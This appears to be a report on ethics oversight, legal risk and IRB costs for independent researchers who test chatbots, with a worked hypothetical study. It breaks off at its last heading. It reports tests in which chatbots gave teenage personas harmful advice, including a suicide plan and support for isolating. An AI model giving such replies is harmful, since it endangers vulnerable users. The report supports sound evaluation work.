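# Ethics oversight and legal protection for independent researchers evaluating AI systems

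## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what do they lack?

Independent evaluators of AI systems do not work for the companies that build them. They mostly test products the public already uses, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, and companion chatbots that act as a friend or partner. They use the system as ordinary users would, or try to make it fail, and then publish their findings. Some work at universities. Others are freelancers, journalists, artists, security researchers or staff of small nonprofits. Those outside universities usually have no ethics board to review studies that involve people, no legal department, and no right to keep the account they test with.

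Outside testing exists largely because developers have reasons to go easy on themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told a Stanford workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders, on how much they disclosed about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

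Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside papers topic by topic, so they included only papers that reported a test, while a developer's report scored 0 on every topic it skipped. The scores also measure detail, and a detailed test can still be bad. But the gap fits what developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders cannot supply everything that developers leave out, since only the developer knows what a model cost to train or how it treated the workers who labeled the data.

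### First, second and third parties

The terms for different kinds of AI evaluation come from auditing. In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the system; in second-party evaluation, contractors the developer chooses test it; and in third-party evaluation, independent evaluators do. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, defines third-party evaluators as organizations with no contractual relationship to the developer. Taken literally, that definition is too strict, because anyone who opens an account with a chatbot accepts a contract with the company behind it, so a more useful test is whether the developer hired the evaluator.

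In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on how people report problems in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place the three kinds of evaluator on a spectrum of independence. They argue that third parties offer advantages the other two cannot: there are far more potential evaluators outside a company than inside it, and they bring perspectives and expertise that its staff lack, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

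Companies often use the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, writes of "third-party assessments" that its member firms arrange for their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, committed to embedding outside evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that tensions over publishing the findings have already begun. They add that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read. An evaluator who works inside a lab on those terms sees much more than an outsider does, but is closer to a contractor than to an independent evaluator.

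*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It defines independent evaluators as people who can use their own judgment about methods and results, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also need the means to run and repeat their tests and to keep testing over time. A freelancer with an ordinary chatbot subscription can judge and publish freely, but may not be able to keep testing, because the company under test also supplies the account.

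### Who the outside evaluators are

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits, lists regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialized law firms among those who oversee algorithmic systems from outside. Outside evaluators also include security researchers, who look for weaknesses in software, very often as volunteers. Several AI developers now pay them for some kinds of findings. Artists also test AI systems. Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues recount in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

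Several nonprofits have focused on what chatbots tell children. Adult researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) used accounts registered to children to talk for 50 hours with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund and a partner organization tested five therapist characters on the same platform and found that several gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote to a chatbot as a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that 44% of the replies contained harmful content, including a written suicide plan.

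Common Sense Media, a larger group that rates media for families, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026. The testers posed as 13-year-olds, Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. For prompts that the group's clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the change and 23% after. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the accounts' parental controls were fully active. Fowler concedes that activation can take several hours but says the failures continued well beyond that.

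The same group takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This makes it only partly independent, though in this case it still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children.

*Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. The contractors had no tie to the developers they tested, so they were technically third parties, and their method closely resembled that of the nonprofits. But they worked for a competitor with its own chatbot, and a company of Meta's size has its own lawyers. A parents' group or an artist who does the same thing is in a much weaker position.

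### Two kinds of protection

An evaluation can harm both the people it affects and the researcher who runs it. Ethics oversight protects the first group, which includes volunteers upset by a chatbot and people whose private messages end up in a dataset. Researchers need legal protection because they can lose an account, receive a threatening letter or face a lawsuit. An ethics board's approval does not bind the company whose product is being tested, and a study can still harm people even if the company permits it.

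In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) provide ethics oversight by reviewing research on people before it starts. Elsewhere, they are usually called research ethics committees. The Ronin Institute's *Human Subjects Research policy*, which covers scholars who work outside universities, states that these boards exist to prevent harm and that they cover research using surveys and people's data as well as direct contact.

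A company's terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use its system. They include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and outputs. Longpre and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, and that the company can then close the account or go to court.

This is awkward for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave badly. A red teamer who wants to know whether a chatbot will give a teenager instructions for self-harm has to ask for them, and usage policies generally prohibit such requests. To the company, the request looks the same as one from a user who intends to follow the instructions.

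The phrase "good-faith research" is an attempt to tell the two apart. It means testing done to find and fix flaws, and designed to avoid harming people. The US Department of Justice used a similar definition for computer security in 2022, and the 2024 paper extends it to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally prohibits. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw broadly, as any behavior or condition of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not it has caused harm.

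A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that shields good-faith research from legal action if the researcher follows stated conditions. A technical safe harbor is a company's promise not to suspend or restrict accounts used for such research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both.

### What a university supplies

Researchers at universities and teaching hospitals already have access to an ethics board. Two Boston studies show that this access is valuable even when the work involves no participants. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with 10 chatbots. The chatbots endorsed 19 of 60 dangerous or unwise proposals, and nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month without human contact. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer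 Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) presented 25 chatbots with teenage emergencies such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. Pediatricians judged 83% of replies from general assistants appropriate, compared with 22% of those from companion chatbots.

Clark, who works at Boston University's medical school, states that the study needed no IRB approval because it involved no human participants. Brewster and colleagues could cite an exemption from the IRB at Boston Children's Hospital. An unaffiliated researcher might reach the same conclusion about the same test, but has no institutional board to confirm it. This can matter a lot later, because publishers and funders often ask for IRB approval, as the Ronin Institute notes.

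Independent researchers can also get ethics review through a coauthor's institution. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 representatives of AI developers with approval from the ethics committee at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, and three of the paper's many authors list their own affiliation as "Independent". A researcher working alone has no coauthor whose committee could review the work.

A university also typically employs lawyers who can read a company's terms before a study starts and respond if the company complains afterwards, and carries insurance against claims by people injured by its research. How far either covers an employee's test of a particular chatbot depends on the university's policies. A freelancer who gets a letter from a company's lawyers must pay for advice or comply.

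Outside researchers may also lack standing with AI companies. Some developers run researcher access programs that give selected outsiders credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that admission can depend on personal connections, and that applicants without them may never hear back. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among themselves and their colleagues. It also leaves out researchers already deterred by fear of legal trouble, so it may well understate the problem. Nonprofits sometimes gain standing by working with a university. For example, Torney (2025), in Senate testimony for Common Sense Media, described tests on teen-modeled accounts conducted with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine.

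A university gives participants a fairly complete system of oversight, but it protects the researcher less, because a professor's account is subject to the same terms as anyone else's. The 2024 paper was written mostly by people with university posts, yet it still described colleagues who chose tamer subjects for fear of the consequences. Institutions also do not guarantee control over the tools. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them, never achieved more than partial independence.

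### An example study

A hypothetical researcher with no employer wants to know whether a popular companion chatbot is safe for lonely or distressed people. She has savings, an ordinary paid account and a three-part plan.

In Part A she sends the chatbot 500 scripted prompts while posing as a distressed 15-year-old, much as Clark did on a smaller scale. This raises the legal question of what she risks by giving a false age and writing about self-harm on a service whose terms may forbid both.

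Part B needs other people, so it raises questions of research ethics. She pays 200 adults to talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes each and measures their mood before and after. Who should review the plan before it starts, and what does she owe a participant who comes away feeling worse?

For Part C, 40 users of the chatbot donate their past chat logs, in which they mention friends and relatives, sometimes by name and in connection with illness, money or sex. This raises the privacy question of whether the donors' consent can cover these people, who do not know that the study exists.

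## When does an AI evaluation legally need ethics review?

No single US law requires ethics review for all research on people. The main federal regulation, the 1991 Common Rule, mostly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it generally doesn't apply to a freelancer testing a chatbot with her own money. Some states, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and academic journals have their own requirements, and universities usually apply the Common Rule's definitions even to research it doesn't cover. Those definitions are therefore the starting point for an evaluator, whatever the source of funding.

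### What counts as research

Section 46.102 of the regulation, as it appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An evaluator who sends a fixed set of prompts to a chatbot and publishes the failure rate easily meets this definition, because she wants readers to learn how the chatbot will treat other people. A mother who tries the same prompts only to decide whether her son can have an account does not meet it.

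The definition of research excludes journalism that focuses on the particular people it describes, such as an article about one family and their son's conversations with a chatbot. A newspaper that recruited 200 readers and reported the average change in their mood would have a weaker claim to the exclusion, because its findings would be about chatbot users in general.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS, thought that collecting data to test an AI tool meant for a wider population is research, just as it would be for a new diagnostic device (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). Some people have argued that testing an AI model is not research, but the committee accepted this only where nobody will apply the algorithm beyond its original dataset. The advice never had the force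 of law, and HHS terminated the committee in March 2025.

### Who counts as a human subject

A human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and then uses it, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Interaction includes communicating with the subject, and intervention includes changing the subject's environment for research purposes. A researcher who sends volunteers a link and asks them to talk to a chatbot has probably both interacted with them and intervened, even if she never meets them.

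Most tests of a model alone do not legally require ethics review, because neither the chatbot nor the tester's fictional 15-year-old is a living person. This is why Clark's test of therapy bots needed no approval. Alarming prompts do not change this, since the definition of a human subject depends on whose information the researcher collects.

Other people can still become subjects in such a test without the evaluator noticing. Suppose she pays ten people to rate the chatbot's replies. If she uses the ratings only to grade the replies, she can argue that she has learned about the chatbot, not the raters. That argument fails if she also compares how men and women rated the same reply. It may be weak even without that comparison. SACHRP considered a similar argument about faces in images scraped from websites and concluded that the rule was never meant to make researchers ask whether identifiable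 information is really "about" the person it identifies.

Private information includes what people share for a specific purpose and reasonably expect will not be made public, which describes most chatbot conversations. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. The rule does not cover research on existing information that is not identifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). So a study of old chat logs with every identifying detail removed may involve no human subject.

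The identifiability standard is probably the weakest part of the definition for AI work. SACHRP warned that people can often be identified by combining datasets, even after their names are removed, and it called a review of the standard "overdue". The revised rule required agencies to review the standard within a year and at least every four years after that. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the standard's adequacy as an open issue for policymakers.

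### What makes the rule binding

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, regardless of the organization's size or type. A three-person nonprofit that spends a federal grant on a user study must comply, and unless the study is exempt, the nonprofit must first assure the agency in writing that it will comply. A researcher who funds her own study generally has no obligations under the rule.

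Universities extend the Common Rule through their own policies. The blog essay *Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* (2025) reports that MIT, the Mayo Clinic and the University of Michigan do not promise the government that they will apply the Common Rule to research without federal money. Their internal policies still require IRB approval for all research with human subjects.

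Such policies can also cover what employees do in their spare time. The University of California, San Francisco requires approval from its staff and students wherever they do the study and whoever funds it, while Columbia requires it only for work connected with their institutional responsibilities. A part-time lecturer who tests chatbots with volunteers at weekends may therefore need an approval that someone without a university job would not. The essay's author estimates a 40% chance that it contains a significant error, so employees should check the current policy.

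### Exempt research

Research with human subjects is exempt from most of the Common Rule if it fits a listed category. Three of these categories are useful for AI studies.

Surveys and interviews are exempt if the researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily reveal who gave them, or if disclosing the answers would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. A survey about using ChatGPT to draft emails would easily qualify. If a survey asks people what they have told a companion chatbot about their affairs, and the researcher keeps their names, it is exempt only after a "limited IRB review", in which a board checks the plans for protecting privacy and confidentiality.

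The category of benign behavioral interventions covers experiments on adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and deciding how to share a small sum of money. Planning a holiday with a chatbot is much like these activities, unlike discussing suicidal thoughts with one.

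This category also requires that the data come from participants' spoken or written responses or from audiovisual recording, so a study that also tracked heart rates would probably not qualify. The conditions on identity and disclosure are the same as for surveys. A researcher who misleads participants about the study's purpose loses the exemption unless they agreed beforehand that she might mislead them.

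Secondary research uses information that already exists for some other purpose. The research is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifying the people concerned, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. SACHRP thought this category could cover much AI research. It described much of that work as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective", because the exemptions were written before AI research used so much data. People who post on social media, for example, may not expect researchers to use their posts.

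HHS has extra rules for research on children that narrow the exemptions. The exemption for benign interventions applies only to adults. For minors, the exemption that normally covers surveys applies only to educational tests and to observation of public behavior in which the researcher takes no part. Under these rules, a survey of 15-year-olds about companion chatbots would need IRB review even if it were anonymous.

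The regulation does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. In theory an institution could let its researchers decide for themselves, but nearly all institutions require an application, according to *Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* The regulation does not require an unaffiliated researcher without federal funding to get an exemption decision, though a journal may still ask for one. If an exemption depends on limited IRB review, she cannot do that review herself.

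### Health chatbots and the FDA

FDA rules depend on the product under study, regardless of who funds the research. They require IRB review for many clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, and software can be a medical device. *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, UMass Lowell's guide for its researchers, distinguishes devices from other software by their purpose. A chatbot that gives healthy students general tips on stress, sleep and exercise may well be a wellness product outside the device rules. Software that a company offers for detecting, predicting or treating an illness probably is a device.

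UMass Lowell warns researchers that calling a product "wellness" is not enough to keep a study outside the FDA's rules if the study's design, questionnaires or recruitment materials show that they are evaluating the product as a diagnosis or treatment. For example, the rules may cover a study of whether a mindfulness chatbot relieves depression but not one of whether people enjoy using it.

Unless a device study is exempt from the FDA's investigational device rules, an IRB decides whether its risk is "nonsignificant". If the risk is significant, the FDA must approve the study before it starts. This judgment is separate from the Common Rule's idea of minimal risk, so a study can be minimal risk and still involve an investigational device. A federally funded study of a health chatbot may have to satisfy both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that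 the FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule but had not finalized the change by April 2026.

The FDA's ethics review requirement applies even to researchers without an employer. The FDA has stated that a doctor in private practice needs IRB approval for a clinical investigation the agency regulates. But a clinical investigation must involve human subjects, so the requirement also doesn't cover an evaluator who tests a therapy chatbot with an invented patient's complaints.

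### New York, Virginia and Maryland

*Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* argues that New York and Virginia make independent research on people "fully illegal". Under both states' laws, anyone who conducts human research "shall affiliate himself with an institution or agency" that has a review committee. How much this affects a chatbot study depends on what each law means by human research and by affiliation.

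New York Public Health Law's *Definitions* limits human research to investigations that involve "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". This is much narrower than the essay's summary, which has the law covering all research with human subjects. A survey about chatbots involves no intervention on anyone's body. A conversation meant to change someone's mood is a harder case. The statute mentions psychological intervention and counts psychological injury as a possible harm, which suggests that talk alone could be enough. But its opening section, in St. Lawrence University's *New York State Public Health Law*, is about medical or psychological research upon a person's "body" and warns of irreversible damage. In a chatbot study, the software also does the talking, not the researcher. The law probably doesn't cover a short conversation with a consumer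 chatbot, but a researcher who recruits distressed people should not rely on that reading.

Where New York's law applies, participants must consent in writing. Only licensed health professionals, or people whom a review committee judges competent, may conduct the research. The state's health commissioner must approve the committee's members. Research that is subject to federal rules and complies with them is exempt. New York Public Health Law's *Applicability* (2019) also lets institutions that already do federally regulated research qualify for the exemption by attesting that their other studies follow the same rules, an option unavailable to a person working alone.

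Virginia's law is broader. *Human Research*, in the Code of Virginia, covers any systematic investigation that uses human subjects and aims at generalized knowledge, and it does not mention the body. It exempts most surveys and interviews, unless the answers are sensitive and the researcher records who gave them. It also exempts the study of existing records if the researcher does not record identities. But it has no exemption for benign interventions, and a study in which people talk to a chatbot and then report their mood is more than a survey.

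The law also does not cover research that is exempt under section 46.101(b) of the federal regulation. Code of Virginia's *Definitions* still cited that section in July 2026, although the 2018 federal revision had moved the exemptions to section 46.104 and left 46.101(b) empty. A court could take the citation to mean the current list, the old list or nothing at all, and the old list had no category for benign behavioral interventions. A researcher in Virginia therefore cannot safely assume that a federal exemption also exempts her from the state law.

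Virginia's consent rule is another obstacle, because participants must sign a form in front of a witness, which is hard to arrange with 200 people online. A committee can waive the written form, but only if the form would be the sole record linking the person to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality.

Virginia and New York do not necessarily bar independent researchers, because neither state's law defines affiliation or makes employment a condition of it. Virginia defines an institution to include any organization that a person, firm or other legal entity owns or operates, so a company that runs a review committee plausibly qualifies. The state health department's *Regulations for the Conduct of Human Research*, in the Virginia Administrative Code, defines "affiliated with the institution" to include contracting with it. Those regulations may not govern private research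 at all, but they suggest that a contract with an outside board could be enough. It is less certain that a contract would be enough in New York, because the commissioner must approve the board's members. In both states, a researcher whose study the law covers still needs a committee.

Enforcement looks light. Virginia's chapter allows an institution to seek an injunction but sets no fine of its own. The essay found no one who had ever been charged for skipping IRB review.

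According to the essay, Maryland's House Bill 917, passed in 2002, is generally understood to require IRB approval for all research with human subjects, though the essay describes the law's text as extremely confusing. Universities commonly understand the law to extend the federal rules to research regardless of who funds it. If they are right, a Maryland freelancer faces the same test as someone with a federal grant and should be able to use the same exemptions. The essay found no comparable requirement in California, despite many claims that one exists.

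### Journals and conferences

In practice, many evaluators need ethics review because a publisher requires it. Almost all journals that publish research on people require IRB approval, according to *Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* Nature, Springer and Taylor & Francis journals require the committee's name and a reference number. *Science* requires approval but seems not to require the details until an editor requests them. Journals vary in how they check, but some have retracted papers after learning that approval was missing. IRBs generally do not approve a study after it has finished, so a researcher who may want to publish has to decide whether to seek approval before she recruits anyone.

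Some studies also need an entry in a public registry. Many medical journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it in advance. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, calls for registration of all research involving human subjects, according to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026). A chatbot study can count as a clinical trial, because the Common Rule's definition includes any study, with or without a drug, that assigns people to an intervention to measure its effect on "biomedical or behavioral health-related outcomes".

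AI conferences have tended to be more flexible. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2021 with questions about risks to participants and, where applicable, IRB approval. An author whose country and institution require no approval can say so, although reviewers may still object to how the study treated people.

### Other countries

Other countries have similar gaps. The United Kingdom legally requires ethics review only for some kinds of research on people, such as clinical trials of medicines and research with adults who cannot consent. Universities there require it more widely by policy. Canada's main research ethics policy binds institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies, so a self-funded individual is mostly outside it, much as in the United States.

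European Union law requires ethics review for clinical trials of medicines and leaves the rules for most other research to member states. But EU data protection law can apply to an evaluator who handles people's chat logs, regardless of who funds the work. The European Research Area Forum updated its guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026, but they are not binding, as *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) notes.

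### The example study

The hypothetical researcher has no employer and uses her own savings, so the Common Rule does not apply to any part of her plan. The other rules apply differently to each part.

Part A, the 500 scripted prompts, is research but involves no human subjects. The FDA rules and the New York and Virginia laws also apply only when there are human subjects, so none of them requires review. She should still watch for cases where a real person becomes involved. If a message about self-harm brings in a human moderator, and she records and analyzes the moderator's responses, the moderator may become a subject.

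Part B, the mood study with 200 paid adults, plainly involves human subjects. It may not qualify for the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, even though the sessions last only 20 minutes and the adults consent, because the intervention must be harmless. She is running the study because she suspects that the chatbot may be bad for lonely or distressed people, so she can hardly tell a board that she has no such worry. Her case for an exemption would be stronger if she recruited people who were not in distress and gave them a neutral topic, but she would learn much less.

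A board would probably want to look closely at Part B. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) gives the personal view of a reviewer for Emory University's IRB. Huang considers a model's mistakes in analyzing old scans mainly a scientific problem if nobody acts on the results, but a chatbot that invents advice about cancer while talking to a participant may be a safety problem. Huang would usually bring in an AI expert when participants talk directly to a chatbot that has no fixed script.

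The requirements also depend on where she lives. Virginia's law probably covers Part B, New York's may not, and in Maryland she should expect to need board review or at least an exemption. The FDA's rules probably do not apply if she studies an ordinary companion chatbot and general mood. They might apply if she chooses a chatbot that claims to treat depression, or sets out to test whether an ordinary one does. If she treats mood as a health outcome, she should also register the study before recruiting.

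In Part C, the 40 donors are subjects because she communicates with them and studies their logs. Their friends and relatives are also subjects if the logs contain private details about them and she can readily identify them. The exemption for secondary research fits the donors poorly because it requires that she not contact them. It could fit the friends and relatives if she records nothing that identifies them, though it would be better still if donors removed names and other identifying details before sending the logs.

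If she needs the names, Part C would require IRB review under the federal standard, but the relatives might still never hear of the study. A board can waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. SACHRP thought most AI research on existing data would very likely qualify for a waiver.

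## Where can an unaffiliated researcher get ethics review?

A researcher with no institution can pay an outside institutional review board (IRB) to review her study, or work with someone whose university will review it. Researchers have long paid outside boards. In 1981 the FDA began to require review of the research it regulates even when doctors did it in private offices. It told them they could use an existing IRB, or one that a sponsor, hospital or nonprofit had created. The FDA later suggested that this rule had encouraged the growth of commercial IRBs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

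### Commercial boards

The two largest commercial boards, WCG and Advarra, review many drug trials. Four New York medical centers founded a smaller board, BRANY, in 1998 because their own boards were often too slow and costly for industry trials, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. An AI evaluator would fit among BRANY's customers, since its price request form, *Request an IRB Fee Schedule*, has boxes for independent researchers and for social and behavioral studies.

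These boards set their prices for companies. WCG IRB's *2026 Standard Fee Schedule* (2026) lists $1,994 for reviewing a study and $1,646 for reviewing the investigator, so a study with one researcher would probably cost $3,640. Advarra's *IRB Fee Schedule* (2025) lists a single fee of $3,100 for both. BRANY's *IRB Fee Schedule* (2025) lists $2,480, whether or not the full board has to meet.

Advarra and BRANY charge less for an exempt determination, in which the board only confirms that a study is exempt. WCG's *IRB Review Costs* states that the company charges the same protocol fee for exempt, expedited and full board review.

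Fees at WCG, BRANY and Advarra rose by about 5% from one year's schedule to the next. WCG IRB's *2025 Standard Fee Schedule* (2025) listed a study review at $1,899, and BRANY's *IRB Fee Schedule* (2024) listed an initial review at $2,360. Advarra (2024) charged $1,280 for a change of investigator, and $1,345 a year later.

### Smaller boards open to outsiders

Several nonprofits run boards that accept outside studies. In *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Services*, the New York Academy of Medicine invites community nonprofits and independent investigators to use its board, and describes the service as affordable without giving a price. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research group that tests antipoverty programs, charges outside projects $500 on top of its ordinary fees. The Denver Museum of Nature & Science has one of the cheapest boards, at $500 for an expedited review and $900 for a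 full one. It accepts "eligible external researchers", but its experience is in visitor studies and community projects, so an evaluator should ask whether a chatbot study would be eligible.

North Star Review Board (2025), another nonprofit, advertises simple fees meant for sites with little funding and promises to explain each decision. It also advises on or reviews research that no regulation covers, according to MANP's *North Star Review Board*, an entry in a directory of Maine nonprofits. Most self-funded AI evaluations fall into that category.

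The people who run a small firm that evaluates social programs founded VIRB in 2021 because they were tired of paying universities thousands of dollars for ethics review and waiting a month or more for a decision. Independent AI evaluators face a similar problem. *IRBs for Everyone*, which Stoeklen wrote for the firm, gives an average VIRB review time of seven days. This is the firm's own figure, and it does not separate simple studies from difficult ones.

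### Universities that review outside studies

Some universities sell reviews to outsiders, usually for less than the commercial boards charge. The University of Southern Maine (2024) reviews studies for individual investigators as well as institutions, and doubles most initial fees if a company sponsors the research. Rutgers, which has not raised its prices since 2020, charges outside investigators $250 for an exempt determination. However, its procedure refers to invoicing "the Rutgers PI" (the principal investigator, who leads the study), so someone with no contact there would need to ask first whether she can submit alone.

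The University of Montana's *External Reviews* lists a single $1,500 fee for research funded by a foundation or nonprofit. Industry-funded studies cost $1,000 to $1,750 for the first review. A self-funded researcher fits neither category, so she would have to ask for a price. The university reviews only proposals in fields its board knows, and may decline any request.

| Board and year of prices | Exempt determination | Expedited review | Full board review |
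|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WCG IRB, 2026 | $1,994 or more | $3,640 | $3,640 |
| Advarra, 2025 | $1,345 | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| BRANY, 2025 | $1,105 | $2,480 | $2,480 |
| Innovations for Poverty Action, undated | $2,300 | $2,300 | $3,000 |
| Denver Museum of Nature & Science, undated | not listed | $500 | $900 |
| University of Southern Maine, 2024 | $500 | $750 | $1,500 |
| Rutgers, 2020 | $250 | $750 | $2,500 |

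The prices are for one researcher at one site with no company sponsor. The Innovations for Poverty Action prices include the $500 charge for outside projects.

### Partners and affiliation

Working with a professor can make review free, but the professor has to do some of the research. Montana waives the fee it charges outsiders if a member of its faculty or staff leads the study and actively takes part, for example by designing it or analyzing the data. Montana's "faculty affiliates" hold an honorary title but are not employees, so they must either find a full-time faculty member to lead the study or pay as outsiders. Rutgers lets community researchers pair with one of its investigators if the project has no outside sponsor.

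A partnership can also bring in a second institution's rules. If both partners' institutions have boards, one can agree to rely on the other's review by signing a reliance agreement, which sets out who is responsible for which protections. A researcher with no institution has nobody to sign for her, and usually needs no such agreement for a study she runs alone. But if she hires a commercial board and then adds a professor to the study, the professor's university may insist on its own review. The Institute for Progress reports that universities typically restrict their academics to the in-house board, though federal rules would let them use another.

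Groups such as the Ronin Institute give independent scholars an affiliation to put on their papers. Membership does not necessarily include ethics review, so a researcher who joins for that purpose should ask which board reviews members' studies and who pays for the review.

### What a submission involves

The main document is the protocol, or study plan. For Part B of the example study, the researcher would explain in the protocol how she will recruit 200 adults, which chatbot they will use, what she will ask them to discuss, how she will measure their mood, and when she will stop a session. She would attach the consent form, recruitment advertisement and mood questionnaire. The Denver Museum of Nature & Science also asks for a detailed plan for protecting participants' privacy.

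Boards usually want proof that the researcher has recently taken a course on protecting research participants. Most of these courses are online, and VIRB's founders built their own for people who work in community settings. BRANY vets first-time investigators at no extra charge. A researcher without a research degree can expect questions about her experience, and she may need to name a clinician who will help with Part B.

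The board first decides whether the study is research with human subjects, and then how closely to review it. An exempt study gets a short administrative check. In an expedited review, one experienced member can review certain studies that pose no more than minimal risk. The full board meets to discuss riskier studies. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution.

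The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve it, the board must find that the researcher has minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given what people may learn from the study. The board also checks the arrangements for consent and privacy.

Once the researcher has approval, she needs the board's permission before making any change, called an amendment, unless she must act at once to protect a participant. AI studies may need more amendments than most because companies often replace their models. If, after 80 sessions, the chatbot's developer withdraws the version named in the protocol, she may have to stop and apply again. A protocol that specifies "the version offered to the public on the day of the session" could avoid some of these interruptions, if the board accepts it. A small amendment costs $100 at the Denver museum and $790 at WCG.

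A full board normally reviews a continuing study at least once a year, and BRANY and Advarra charge as much for this as for the first review. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule dropped the yearly review for most minimal-risk studies, but BRANY still charges $550 for an annual status report on them. A researcher with little money therefore has a good reason to finish within a year.

She must also report serious problems, such as a participant who becomes suicidal after a session. BRANY charges $110 for each such report and Advarra charges $380. Charging even a small fee to report harm seems unwise. Innovations for Poverty Action and Rutgers charge nothing for reports of unexpected problems.

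### What Part B would cost

If the researcher finishes Part B within a year and makes one small change to her questionnaire after approval, BRANY would charge her $2,480 for full review, $605 for the amendment and $605 for the closing report, a total of $3,690. The same study would cost $3,500 at Innovations for Poverty Action and $1,750 at the University of Southern Maine, neither of which lists a closing fee. If the boards instead found the study exempt and she changed nothing, she would pay $1,105 at BRANY, $2,300 at Innovations for Poverty Action and $500 at Southern Maine.

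She should budget for a full review, since Part B may well not be exempt. Applying for an exemption first may not cost more, because if a study doesn't qualify, BRANY charges only the fee for the review it needs. A milder version of Part B could halve the bill at Southern Maine, which would charge $875 for an expedited review with a minor amendment.

These are large sums for a self-funded study. Paying each of the 200 participants $10 would cost her $2,000, much less than BRANY's full review.

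### Does a paid board have a reason to approve?

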